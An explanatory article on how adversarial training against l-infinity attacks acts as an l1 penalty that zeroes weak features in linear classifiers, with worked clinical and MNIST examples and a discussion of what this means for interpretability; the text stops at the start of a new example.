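# Robustness to l-infinity attacks as feature selection, and what it implies for interpretability

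## Linear classifiers, bounded attacks and the meaning of sparsity

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give the wrong answer. In an l-infinity attack, the attacker may alter every part of the input, but no part by more than a fixed amount, ε (epsilon). A common defence is adversarial training, which means training the model on altered inputs instead of the original ones.

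Training a linear classifier against l-infinity attacks has the side effect of shrinking many of its weights to zero or close to it, so part of the input tends to stop affecting the answer. Statisticians get a similar result on purpose with the lasso, a form of regression that penalises large weights and keeps only some of the variables. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, noted the similarity to such penalties. They also described the weights of a neural network that they had trained against attacks as "more localized and interpretable". Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, developed the idea further, arguing that a model trained against l-infinity attacks relies on fewer features, so people can explain its answers more concisely. Their argument needs quite a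 few steps to get from the arithmetic to a claim about what people understand.

### A classifier with three features

Suppose a clinic wants to detect a disease from three blood measurements. Each measurement is a feature, meaning one coordinate of the input. (In an image, the features are the pixels.) Call the features x₁, x₂ and x₃, and let each one stand for the patient's distance above or below the average, on a common scale. The label y is +1 for an ill patient and −1 for a healthy one. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its weight, and adds up the results:

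score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

A positive score means "ill" and a negative score means "healthy". Most linear classifiers also add a constant to the score, but this constant doesn't change the effect of an attack.

With weights (2, −1, 0.5), an ill patient with features (0.6, −0.4, 0.2) gets a score of 1.2 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.7, so the answer is correct. The margin, which is the label times the score, is also 1.7. For a healthy patient with the same measurements, the margin would be −1.7, and a negative margin always means a mistake.

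Training also requires a loss, which measures how bad each answer is. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), is 0.17 for this patient and 0.69 at a margin of zero, and it keeps growing as the margin becomes more negative. The hinge loss is 1 minus the margin, or zero once the margin passes 1. Both losses depend on the patient only through the margin, and neither increases when the margin increases. Standard training chooses the weights that minimize the average loss on the unmodified data.

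### The attack and the defence

An attacker may now change each measurement by up to 0.5, a limit called the attack budget, ε. The attacker lowers x₁ and x₃, whose weights are positive, and raises x₂, whose weight is negative. The features become (0.1, 0.1, −0.3), the score drops to −0.05, and the classifier's output changes to "healthy". The loss rises from 0.17 to 0.72. The three changes reduce the margin by 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The total reduction, 1.75, is ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

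The attacker needed a large budget with only three features, but a small one is enough with hundreds, because the limit applies to each feature separately while the effects on the score add up. Goodfellow and colleagues calculated that if a model has n features and its weights have average size m, the attack moves the score by εmn. They tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s and got 1.6% of the original images wrong. After an attack with ε = 0.25, on pixel values that run from 0 to 1, it got 99% wrong, although people can still read digits altered by that much. The paper also argues that a classifier should not change its answer over differences smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range, because digital images often store only 8 bits per pixel, which discards such differences.

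The name of the attack comes from norms, which are ways of measuring the size of a vector (a list of numbers). For the vector (3, −4, 0):

- the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, 3 + 4 + 0 = 7;
- the l2 norm is the ordinary length, √(9 + 16) = 5;
- the l-infinity norm is the largest absolute value, 4.

An l-infinity attack with budget ε is any list of changes whose l-infinity norm is at most ε. Each norm has a dual norm, which gives the largest effect a perturbation of size one can have on a linear score. The dual of l-infinity is l1.

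Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem. For a model with weights w, inputs x, labels y and changes δ, it reads:

minimise over w the average of [ the maximum, over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, of loss(x + δ, y; w) ]

In the inner maximisation, the attacker finds the change to an example that most raises the current model's loss. The engineer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed examples, which is the outer minimisation. The two steps alternate throughout training because the worst change for the old weights may not be the worst for the new ones. In a neural network no simple formula gives the worst change, so Mądry and colleagues search for it with projected gradient descent. They move every feature a small step in whichever direction raises the loss, pull back any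 feature that has moved more than ε from its original value, and repeat. A linear classifier doesn't need this search, because the worst change shifts every feature with a nonzero weight by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, as in the blood example.

### Three measures of sparsity

A vector is sparse when most of its entries are exactly zero. If a linear classifier gives a feature zero weight, that feature does not affect any of its answers, and the clinic could stop measuring it. People also use "sparse" more loosely for a vector in which a few entries make up most of the total, but "approximately sparse" is a safer term for that.

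Counting zeros is the most direct measure of sparsity, but Hurley and Rickard (2008) note in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* that it treats a tiny nonzero entry the same as a huge one and has no useful derivative, so gradient descent cannot minimise it. The l1 norm is the usual substitute because it is easy to minimise and often leads to the same zeros, but it mostly measures how large the entries are.

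The Gini index, which economists devised to measure inequality of wealth, tells how unequal they are. Sort the absolute values from the smallest, c₁, to the largest, c_N, and let T be their total. Then

Gini = 1 − 2 × the sum over k of (c_k / T) × (N − k + ½) / N

The index is 0 when all entries are equal and 1 − 1/N when only one is nonzero, which is nearly 1 for a long vector.

Two vectors are enough to set these measures against each other. The last row is the second vector divided by 100.

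| Vector | Exact zeros | l1 norm | Gini index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| (17, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 20 | 0.60 |
| (0.17, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |

The vector (1, 1, 0, 0) is sparser than (17, 1, 1, 1) by the number of zeros or the l1 norm, but less sparse by the Gini index. Dividing the second vector by 100 reverses the l1 ranking and leaves its number of zeros and Gini index unchanged. Dividing all of a linear classifier's weights by 100, along with its constant if it has one, changes none of its answers, because every score keeps its sign. A small l1 norm therefore doesn't prove that a model has dropped any features.

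Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures of sparsity against six criteria, and only the Gini index met them all. One criterion, "Robin Hood", requires sparsity to fall when some of a large entry's value is moved to a smaller one. For example, changing (0, 1, 3, 5) to (0, 2, 3, 4) leaves the l1 norm at 9 and the number of zeros at one, but lowers the Gini index from 0.47 to 0.36. The Gini index is therefore a good measure of concentration, but it cannot show that any feature has gone, since a vector can have a high Gini index and no zeros.

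### Attribution methods

In a linear classifier, the weights show how much each feature counts. A neural network has no single weight per feature, so researchers use attribution methods, which assign each feature a contribution to a particular output.

The simplest is the input gradient, which is how much the model's output changes per small change in each feature at a given input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified it by analogy with the linear case. Near any one image, a network's score is roughly linear, and the gradient gives the weights of that approximation. The blood classifier's gradient is (2, −1, 0.5) for every patient, whereas a network's gradient differs from image to image.

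A saliency map shows such numbers as an image. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel and, for colour images, the largest such value across the colour channels. Bright pixels are those where a small change would move the score most.

A gradient can miss a feature that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x is the only reason the output is 1. Their solution, integrated gradients, averages each feature's gradient along a straight line from a baseline input, such as an all-black image, to the actual input. It then multiplies that average by the change in the feature. In the example, with a baseline of x = 0, the gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest,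 so the attribution to x is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the entire output.

The attributions always add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. With the average patient as baseline, the ill patient's three measurements get 1.2, 0.4 and 0.1, which add up to the score of 1.7. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that their method was the only one of its kind to meet certain natural requirements. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. They also give other sets of requirements that, within a class of methods, only integrated gradients meets.

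### What "interpretable" can mean

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers used the word "interpretable" for several distinct ideas, often without saying which. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, write that the field still has no agreed definition, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls the concept ill-defined. Three meanings matter for sparse models.

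One meaning of interpretability is that a person can follow the model's calculation. Lipton asks whether someone could work through every step from the input and weights to the prediction in a reasonable time. This is easy for the blood classifier, which needs three multiplications and two additions, but not for a linear classifier with ten thousand nonzero weights. Lipton points out that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a very large linear model. Weights that are exactly zero make the calculation easier to follow because each one removes a step.

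People may also call a model interpretable when they can get good explanations of its individual answers, whether or not anyone could redo the calculation. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, ask that such explanations be sparse, stable and faithful. A sparse explanation points to a small set of pixels, and a stable one stays much the same when the input changes slightly. A faithful one highlights what the model used, which they test by removing the top-ranked pixels and measuring how fast accuracy falls. An explanation can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a map that highlighted the same central pixel in every image would be sparse and stable but almost certainly unfaithful.

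Finally, the features may or may not be human-meaningful, that is, recognisable to people and acceptable to them as a reason for the label. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, describe a lasso model that helps social workers decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. It uses more than 400 features, all made by hand and worded in ordinary language, but most of the social workers' confusion and distrust came from the features and not from the model or the type of explanation. One feature was worded "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others, such as those about food aid to the family, seemed to them unrelated to the risk. Barbiero and colleagues add that interpretability is relative to the user and a matter of degree. A doctor will understand more from three blood measurements than most patients will. If the measurements had no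 names, people could still calculate the sum, but they wouldn't know what it represented.

### The argument in six premises

The argument from l-infinity robustness to interpretability has six premises. Goodfellow and colleagues supplied the first. Chalasani and colleagues argue for most of the others, with proofs for one-layer models and experiments for deeper networks.

1. Penalty: an l-infinity attack hurts a linear classifier in proportion to the l1 norm of its weights, so adversarial training penalises that norm.
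2. Sparsity: the penalty makes many of the weights exactly zero.
3. Right features: the weights that survive belong to the features that really predict the label, and the ones that vanish belong to weak or irrelevant features.
4. Transfer to neural networks: adversarial training has the same effect on networks, where input gradients and other attributions become sparse in place of the weights.
5. Better explanations: sparser attributions are better explanations of what the model does.
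6. Human meaning: the features that survive are ones that people can recognise and would accept as reasons for the label.

Someone who only wants a linear model small enough to work through by hand needs just the first two of the argument's six premises, plus the third if the model should also use the right measurements. The claim that adversarial training makes an image classifier's reasons understandable to people needs all six.

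## Why an l-infinity attack penalises the l1 norm of the weights

In the blood example, the attack lowered the margin by ε times the l1 norm of the weights. A few lines of algebra show that this holds for every linear classifier, so the min-max problem of adversarial training reduces to an ordinary minimisation.

### The worst change to an example

Write the score as w·x + b, where w·x stands for w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … and b is the constant. The margin is y(w·x + b). When the attacker adds δ to the features, the margin becomes

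y(w·x + b) + y(w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …)

The attacker wants the second part to be as negative as possible. Each δᵢ appears in only one term and has its own limit, so the attacker can choose the changes one at a time. The lowest possible value of y wᵢδᵢ is −ε|wᵢ|, which the attacker reaches by moving the feature the full ε in the harmful direction. Over all the features, the worst change is

δ = −y ε sign(w)

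where sign(w) replaces each weight with +1, −1 or 0. The margin falls by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), which is ε‖w‖₁. The features x don't appear in the formula for δ, so the same pattern of changes is the worst one for every ill patient, and its opposite is the worst one for every healthy patient.

The loss follows directly. Write it as g(−margin), with g(z) = ln(1 + e^z) for the logistic loss and g(z) = max(0, 1 + z) for the hinge loss. Because g never decreases, the change that lowers the margin most also raises the loss most:

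maximum over δ of g(−y(w·(x + δ) + b)) = g(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))

The right-hand side no longer involves the attacker, so the engineer only needs to minimise the average of that expression over the training data. Both losses stay convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global.

The same reasoning applies to other attacks if we replace the l1 norm of the weights with the matching dual norm. *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (2024) contains a short proof of this kind for the logistic loss and every lp attack. If the clinic's attacker had to keep the Euclidean length of the change below 0.5, the relevant norm would be the l2 norm of the weights, which is 2.29, and the margin would fall by 0.5 × 2.29 = 1.15 instead of 1.75.

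Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the l1 version to research on adversarial examples, and it explains why their attack on the classifier of 3s and 7s succeeded. Their printed formula has an error, which Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) point out in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*. The label multiplies the penalty as well as the score, so the "attack" would lower the loss for examples labelled −1.

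Goodfellow and colleagues also remarked that people could not recognise the attack pattern as related to 3s and 7s. Galloway and colleagues reply that taking the sign of each weight discards its size. The pattern has a noisy border, roughly three to five pixels wide, where the weights are close to zero but not exactly zero. The attacker changes those pixels as much as the ones in the middle of the digit.

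### The effect of dimension

A handwritten digit in MNIST, the standard collection of such images, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If the average size of a weight is 0.02 and ε is 0.25, the attack shifts the score by

0.25 × 784 × 0.02 = 3.92

In logistic regression, a margin of 3.92 means the model gives the correct label a 98% probability. The attack lowers this to 50%, although each pixel changes the margin by only 0.005 on average.

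Random noise of the same size has far less effect. If every weight is 0.02 or −0.02 and each pixel moves up or down by 0.25 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is 0.25 × 0.02 × √784 = 0.14. Training on random noise is therefore a poor substitute for training on attacks. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a neural network with random changes of ±ε, it still got 86.2% of attacked images wrong, compared with 89.4% for a network with no defence.

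A linear classifier's robustness on an input depends on the margin divided by the l1 norm of the weights, which is the smallest budget that can bring the score to zero. A large number of features doesn't make a classifier fragile by itself. If each pixel is replaced with four identical copies that all keep its weight, the attack shifts the score by 15.7, but w·x is also four times as large. For the ill patient, the ratio is 1.7 / 3.5 = 0.486, so a budget of 0.5 was only just enough.

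### A penalty inside the loss

Weight decay is the usual name for a penalty on the size of the weights that engineers add to the training loss. The l1 version, which is also the penalty in the lasso, looks much like adversarial training:

- adversarial training minimises the average of g(ε‖w‖₁ − margin);
- l1 weight decay minimises the average of g(−margin), plus λ‖w‖₁, where λ is a constant that the engineer chooses.

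Adversarial training puts the l1 norm inside the loss function g, whereas weight decay adds it outside. With weight decay, one more unit of l1 norm always adds λ to the objective. In adversarial training, it adds ε times the slope of g, which depends on how well the model classifies each attacked example. For the logistic loss, this slope is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label after the attack.

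| Margin after the attack | Cost per unit of l1 norm, logistic loss | Cost per unit of l1 norm, hinge loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.02ε | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12ε | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50ε | ε |
| −2 | 0.88ε | ε |
| −4 | 0.98ε | ε |

The penalty therefore fades for examples that the model classifies correctly by a large margin. Goodfellow and colleagues considered this the most important difference from l1 weight decay, which applies however large the margin is. They added that the penalty may not fade if the model underfits, meaning that it is too simple to fit even the training data well. Such a model has few large margins, so nearly the full penalty remains and makes the fit even worse.

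Zuo (2018), in *Regularization Effect of Fast Gradient Sign Method and its Generalization*, reached a compatible result for large samples. Adversarial training of a one-layer model behaves like a lasso penalty whose strength is multiplied by the average size of the model's errors. The training also adds a separate bias unless the positive and negative errors balance.

Whether the penalty can vanish depends on the attack budget ε. In *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) studied data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, using the exponential loss, e^(−margin). Let γ be the largest budget that some linear classifier can withstand on every training example. If ε is below γ, the loss under attack can get arbitrarily close to zero but has no minimum, and the weights keep growing. If ε is above γ, a single set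 of weights minimises the loss, and ordinary training with an added norm penalty would give the same weights for some λ.

The exponential loss makes the reason easy to see, because the penalty becomes a common factor for all the examples. Taking logarithms gives

ln(attacked loss) = ε‖w‖₁ + ln(average of e^(−margin))

As the weights grow in the best direction, each extra unit of l1 norm adds ε to the first term and takes about γ off the second. When ε is less than γ, their sum keeps falling as the weights grow. The l1 norm then no longer limits the size of the weights, but it still influences their proportions. Li and colleagues showed that with a suitably small budget, gradient descent turns the weights towards the classifier with the largest l2 margin on the attacked data.

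Galloway and colleagues dispute that the penalty fades in practice. They trained logistic regression on 3s and 7s with ε = 0.25 and report that the l1 norm kept falling until few nonzero weights were left. The final model classified around 96% of the clean images and 71% of the attacked images correctly. They argue that the penalty disappears only for confident correct predictions, which a model can make only if ε is small. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' result if 0.25 is above the threshold for these digits, as the model's 29% error rate on attacked images suggests.

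### Translating the data or scaling the loss

Galloway and colleagues describe the two methods geometrically. They work mainly with the l2 norm, but the argument carries over to l-infinity attacks. Let D be the distance from an example to the decision boundary, measured as the smallest budget that reaches it, and count D as negative if the example is on the wrong side. Then

margin = ‖w‖₁ × D

margin after the attack = ‖w‖₁ × (D − ε)

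Weight decay makes ‖w‖₁ smaller, which scales the loss. With large weights, most correctly classified examples add almost nothing to the loss, and it rises steeply for the others. With small weights, the loss changes gently with distance from the boundary, so nearly every example influences training somewhat. Adversarial training instead shifts every example a distance ε towards the boundary, and any example that was closer than ε ends up on the wrong side. The ill patient moves from 0.486 to −0.014, and multiplying −0.014 by 3.5 gives the earlier margin of −0.05.

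They consider scaling the safer operation because too much weight decay makes a model underfit, while too large an attack budget puts all the training data on the wrong side of the boundary and makes training unstable. In their experiment, adversarial training failed at ε = 0.5. This is unsurprising because, with pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker with this budget can turn any image into the same uniform grey.

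The results don't show that either method is clearly better against the l-infinity attack itself. With an l1 coefficient of 3.25, weight decay gave a test error of about 4% on clean images and 43% on attacked ones. Adversarial training had about the same clean error but a lower attacked error of 29%. Raising the l1 coefficient to 32 reduced weight decay's attacked error to 25%. So the two methods can reach similar robustness on this linear model. One would expect this when most of the data lie where the logistic loss is nearly linear, because a penalty inside the loss then has nearly the same effect as one outside it.

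### More than two classes

A classifier with several classes has one list of weights per class and chooses the class with the highest score. An attacker has to use the same change to the image against every score, but L1 weight decay adds up the absolute values of all the weights, as if the attacker could choose a separate change for each score. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore concluded that weight decay overstates the damage an attack can do.

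A linear classifier with two features and three classes might have weights (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 0), whose l1 norms add up to 11. But changing the first feature moves all three scores equally, so it doesn't affect the predicted class. An attacker trying to turn the first class into the second can only exploit the difference between their weights, (0, 2), and so can shrink the gap between their scores by at most 2ε.

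Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) account for this in their bound on accuracy under attack in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*. They subtract the classes' average weights from each class's weights, which changes no decisions, and then take the l1 norms. In the example, the subtraction leaves (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0), and the norms add up to only 2.

Goodfellow and colleagues expected the overstatement to be worse in deep networks and tested this on a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but L1 weight decay on the first layer was too strong even at a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of ε. The network got stuck at over 5% error on its training data. Smaller coefficients allowed it to learn but brought no benefit.

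This is thin evidence, as Galloway and colleagues object. It is a single result from one trial, for a network whose architecture and depth the paper doesn't give. Galloway and colleagues' own coefficients of 3.25 and 32 are probably not on the same scale, so they probably don't show that a linear model tolerates a far larger penalty. If the loss is an average over examples and pixels run from 0 to 1, any l1 coefficient above 0.5 sets every weight in this kind of logistic regression to zero. The maxout test does at least show that ε isn't a sensible value for λ in a deep network.

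### One budget for all the examples

There is an attacker for whom the penalty sits outside the loss exactly. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, found it five years before Goodfellow and colleagues' paper. A support vector machine is a linear classifier that minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on the norm of its weights. In their setting, the attacker has a single budget c to divide among all the training examples. In the l-infinity case, the largest change to any feature of the first example, plus the largest change to any feature of the second, and so on, may not exceed c. If no linear classifier can separate the training data, then for every choice of weights

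worst total hinge loss = total hinge loss on the clean data + c‖w‖₁

The proof first shows that the total hinge loss can't rise by more than c‖w‖₁, because using part of the budget c on an example raises its loss by at most that part times ‖w‖₁. It then shows that an attacker can reach this bound. Because the data aren't separable, the classifier gets at least one example wrong. That example is on the sloping part of the hinge, so using the whole budget on it raises the loss by the full c‖w‖₁.

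Suppose the blood classifier, whose weights have an l1 norm of 3.5, gives patients A, B and C margins of 1.7, 0.4 and −0.2. The table compares two attackers. One has a perturbation budget of 0.5 in total and uses it all on patient C, while the other has 0.5 for each patient.

| Patient | Margin | Hinge loss, clean | Hinge loss, 0.5 in total | Hinge loss, 0.5 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
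| A | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 1.05 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2.35 |
| C | −0.2 | 1.20 | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| Total | | 1.80 | 3.55 | 6.35 |

The shared budget adds c‖w‖₁ = 1.75 to the loss, and the separate budgets add 4.55. That is less than 3 × 1.75 = 5.25 because the attacker wastes 0.7 on patient A, whose margin has to fall below 1 before the loss begins to rise. An attacker with a shared budget of 1.5 would waste nothing and add the full 5.25. Ordinary l1 weight decay thus corresponds to a stronger attacker, who can move unused budget from the confident examples to the others.

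Xu and colleagues preferred the shared budget. If each of the m training examples gets the whole budget c, the total is mc and the penalty can be up to m times as large, which they considered far too cautious for ordinary noise. But a budget per example is more realistic for deliberate attacks, because someone who alters images one at a time can't use one image's unused budget on another. With 10,000 images and an average budget of 0.25 each, a shared budget would let the attacker change a single pixel by 2,500 times its range.

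On separable data, the added penalty is only an upper limit on the damage. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) counts non-separability among the mild assumptions that are easy to verify in practice. But a linear classifier can nearly always separate the data when there are more features than examples, and these are often the problems in which people most want to drop features.

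*Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) proves that, for linear regression with squared error, the two kinds of budget are the two extremes of one family. Each example i gets its own budget tᵢ, and a number p between 2 and infinity controls how unevenly the attacker may distribute the total. At p = infinity, every example has the same fixed budget, as in adversarial training. At p = 2, the attacker can shift budget towards the examples with the largest errors. Training against this attacker is equivalent to minimising the root-mean-square error plus a multiple of ‖w‖₁, a method called the square-root lasso.

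### Clipping pixels to their range

The formula ε‖w‖₁ assumes that every feature can move by ε in either direction. A pixel with values from 0 to 1 often can't, because a black pixel (0) can't get darker and a white one (1) can't get brighter. Guo and colleagues therefore call the sign attack optimal for linear classifiers only when there are no such limits.

If pixels must stay between 0 and 1, a pixel xᵢ can fall by at most ε or xᵢ, whichever is smaller, and rise by at most ε or 1 − xᵢ. The damage is the sum of each |wᵢ| times the distance its pixel can move in the harmful direction. For example, take the weights (2, −1, 0.5), the pixels (0.1, 1, 0.6) and ε = 0.25. If the label is +1, the attacker can lower the first pixel by only 0.1, cannot raise the second, and can lower the third by the full 0.25. The damage is 0.2 + 0 + 0.125 = 0.325, while the l1 formula, ε‖w‖₁, gives 0.875. If the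 label were −1, all three pixels could move the full 0.25 and the formula would be exact. The penalty therefore depends on the image and its label as well as the weights, and the l1 formula is an upper limit.

Clipping doesn't make the attack harder to compute. Each pixel has its own budget, so an attacker can apply −y ε sign(w), clip the result to the valid pixel range, and still get the worst allowed image. This fails when the pixels share a budget, as in an l1 attack, because clipping afterwards discards budget that the attacker could have used on other pixels. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) therefore enforces the pixel limits during the search.

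It also fails when we ask how small a successful change can be, because when some pixels have no room to move, the others must move further. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) accounts for the range of pixel values and calculates the exact smallest change for linear classifiers. In *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018), accounting for this range raised the guaranteed minimum size of a successful attack by 20% on average.

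The error in the l1 formula depends on the images. According to *SparseFool* (2018), clipping has little effect when an attack makes small changes to many pixels, because few of them leave the valid range. That is reasonable for photographs and small budgets, but clipping matters much more on MNIST. Goodfellow and colleagues describe its pixels as essentially "ink" or "no ink", so nearly every pixel can move in only one direction. If the signs of the weights were unrelated to where the ink is, clipping would remove about half of the shift of 3.92.

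Clipping also weakens the pressure towards zero on useless weights, but doesn't remove it. Suppose a corner pixel is blank in every image. Without clipping, a nonzero weight on that pixel lets the attacker do more damage to both classes. Once pixel values are clipped, the attacker can only add ink there, which hurts just one class. Training still pushes the weight towards zero, because it doesn't help to classify any clean image.

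## Which features a robust linear classifier keeps

Adversarial training penalises the l1 norm of the weights. Some penalties shrink every weight without making any of them zero, but an l1 penalty can make weights exactly zero because the absolute value has a corner at zero. The calculation that explains these zeros also shows which features lose their weights.

### The corner at zero

If the loss without an attacker is ½(w − 0.2)² for a single weight w, the best value of w is 0.2. Adding the penalty 0.25|w| moves the best value to exactly zero. As w rises from zero, the loss falls at a rate of at most 0.2 while the penalty rises at a rate of 0.25, so the total goes up. As w drops below zero, both the loss and the penalty go up.

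The absolute value has a corner at zero, where its slope jumps from −1 to +1. With a penalty of 0.25|w|, the best weight is therefore exactly zero if the slope of the loss there is between −0.25 and 0.25. With 0.125w² instead, the best weight is 0.16. A larger coefficient would bring it closer to zero but never all the way, because w² has no corner and its slope at zero is zero.

If the loss were lowest at 0.6 instead of 0.2, the l1 penalty would move the best weight to 0.35. The general rule, called soft-thresholding, is to move each weight towards zero by ε, or set it to zero if its size is ε or less.

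### The zero-weight condition

In adversarial training the penalty is inside the loss, g(ε‖w‖₁ − margin), so the slope at zero is slightly harder to calculate. Let r be the slope of g at an attacked example. For the logistic loss, r is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label.

Suppose weight j is zero and we raise it slightly. On each example the penalty grows at rate ε and the margin at rate y·xⱼ, so the loss changes at rate r(ε − y·xⱼ). Raising the weight doesn't help if the average of this over the data is zero or more. Lowering the weight gives the mirror image, and together the two conditions are

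−ε ≤ (average of r·y·xⱼ) / (average of r) ≤ ε

The quantity in the middle is a loss-weighted average of y·xⱼ, in which examples that are hard for the model count for more. A weight stays at zero when this average is between −ε and ε, inclusive. For a feature with a nonzero weight, the same calculation shows that this average must equal ε or −ε, depending on the sign of the weight. Because the objective is convex, weights that meet these conditions for every feature, together with the best constant, are optimal for the whole problem.

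For example, suppose the clinic considers adding a fourth blood measurement. For three patients, y·x₄ is 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4, which averages 0.13. After an attack, the present model assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 to these patients' wrong labels. These probabilities add up to 1, so the loss-weighted average is 0.06 + 0.08 − 0.20 = −0.06. With a budget of 0.1, the new measurement gets no weight even though its plain average exceeds the budget, because it helps mainly with the patient whom the model already classifies well.

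In standard training ε is zero, so a weight is zero only if the loss-weighted average is exactly zero, which almost never happens with real measurements. L1 weight decay has a condition similar to that of adversarial training, but it compares λ with the average of r·y·xⱼ without dividing by the average of r. As a model fits the data better, r falls, so a fixed λ excludes increasingly strong features. In adversarial training, the threshold stays at ε, in the same units as the features.

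### Feature strength

The condition is much simpler for a feature that is independent of the others given the label. A model that gives the feature no weight has a higher loss on some patients than on others, but those patients don't have unusual values of this feature. The loss-weighted average then equals the plain average of y·xⱼ, which Chalasani and colleagues call the strength of the feature. (They first shift each feature so that the midpoint between its two class averages is zero.) So an independent feature gets zero weight if its strength is at most ε in size, and a nonzero weight otherwise. If features are correlated given the label, a feature's strength may not determine whether its weight is zero.

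A feature's strength is half the gap between its average for ill patients and its average for healthy ones. An attacker whose budget equals this strength can move both averages to their midpoint, so the feature no longer separates the classes on average.

The threshold doesn't depend on a feature's spread. A measurement that is always 0.2 for ill patients and −0.2 for healthy ones predicts the disease perfectly, but a robust classifier with a budget of 0.25 drops it, because the attacker can reverse its sign every time. The same classifier keeps a very noisy measurement with a strength of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 3, with a tiny weight, although under a normal distribution it would predict the right label only 54% of the time. The classifier selects features by how far an attacker would have to move them, which only partly reflects how well they predict the label.

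### Normally distributed features

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) derives the best robust classifier for two classes with normally distributed features. In its model, feature j has mean μⱼ when the label is +1 and −μⱼ when it is −1, so μⱼ is the feature's strength. Given the label, the features are independent and have the same variance, which we can set to 1. The linear classifier with the fewest errors under an l-infinity attack then has weights equal to the soft-thresholded class mean, or any positive multiple of it.

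When the two classes are equally common and the classifier has no constant, a short derivation starts from the accuracy under attack. The margin is a weighted sum of independent normal variables, so it is normal as well, with mean w·μ and standard deviation ‖w‖₂. The attack lowers every margin by ε‖w‖₁. The classifier is right when the margin is still positive, so

accuracy under attack = Φ( (w·μ − ε‖w‖₁) / ‖w‖₂ )

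where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Since Φ increases with t, the best classifier makes the ratio inside the brackets as large as possible.

The numerator is a sum with one term per feature, wⱼμⱼ − ε|wⱼ|. For a given |wⱼ|, this term is largest when wⱼ has the same sign as μⱼ, and then equals |wⱼ|(|μⱼ| − ε). If |μⱼ| ≤ ε, the term can't be positive. The weight on such a feature should be zero, because any other value would raise the denominator without raising the numerator.

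For the remaining features, the numerator is the dot product of two lists of positive numbers, |wⱼ| and |μⱼ| − ε. For a fixed length ‖w‖₂, it is largest when the two lists are proportional. The best w is therefore proportional to the soft-thresholded mean, and the best ratio is the length of that mean vector. This derivation assumes that at least one feature has a strength above ε. Otherwise, no linear classifier does better than guessing under attack.

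Dobriban and colleagues credit the balanced case to an earlier paper by Goibert and Dohmatob and extend it to classes of unequal size, which changes only the constant. If 20% of patients are ill, the classifier labels a patient ill only when the score exceeds ½ ln(0.8/0.2) = 0.69, but the features and their weights are the same as in the balanced case.

Two further results, both for equally common classes, make the theorem more useful than its narrow setting suggests. Dobriban and colleagues cite a proof by other researchers that no classifier in this model does better than the best linear one, so a neural network would gain nothing by keeping the weak features. They also show that adversarial training with any strictly decreasing loss, such as the logistic loss, leads to the same weights up to scale. The hinge loss is flat beyond a margin of 1, so it may have other solutions as well.

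This analysis assumes that we know the true class means. For a finite sample, Dobriban and colleagues replace the logistic loss with a simpler one, the negative of the margin, and limit the length of w to 1. For any data distribution, the solution is the soft-thresholded sample mean of y·x, rescaled to length 1. But the sample mean is noisy. If a feature has a strength of 0.2 and a variance of 1, its sample strength in 100 examples has a standard deviation of 0.1, so it exceeds a threshold of 0.25 about 31% of the time. With 10,000 examples, it almost never does.

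### One strong feature and a hundred weak ones

Suppose one feature has mean 2, a hundred others have mean 0.2 each, and all have variance 1. The attack budget is 0.25.

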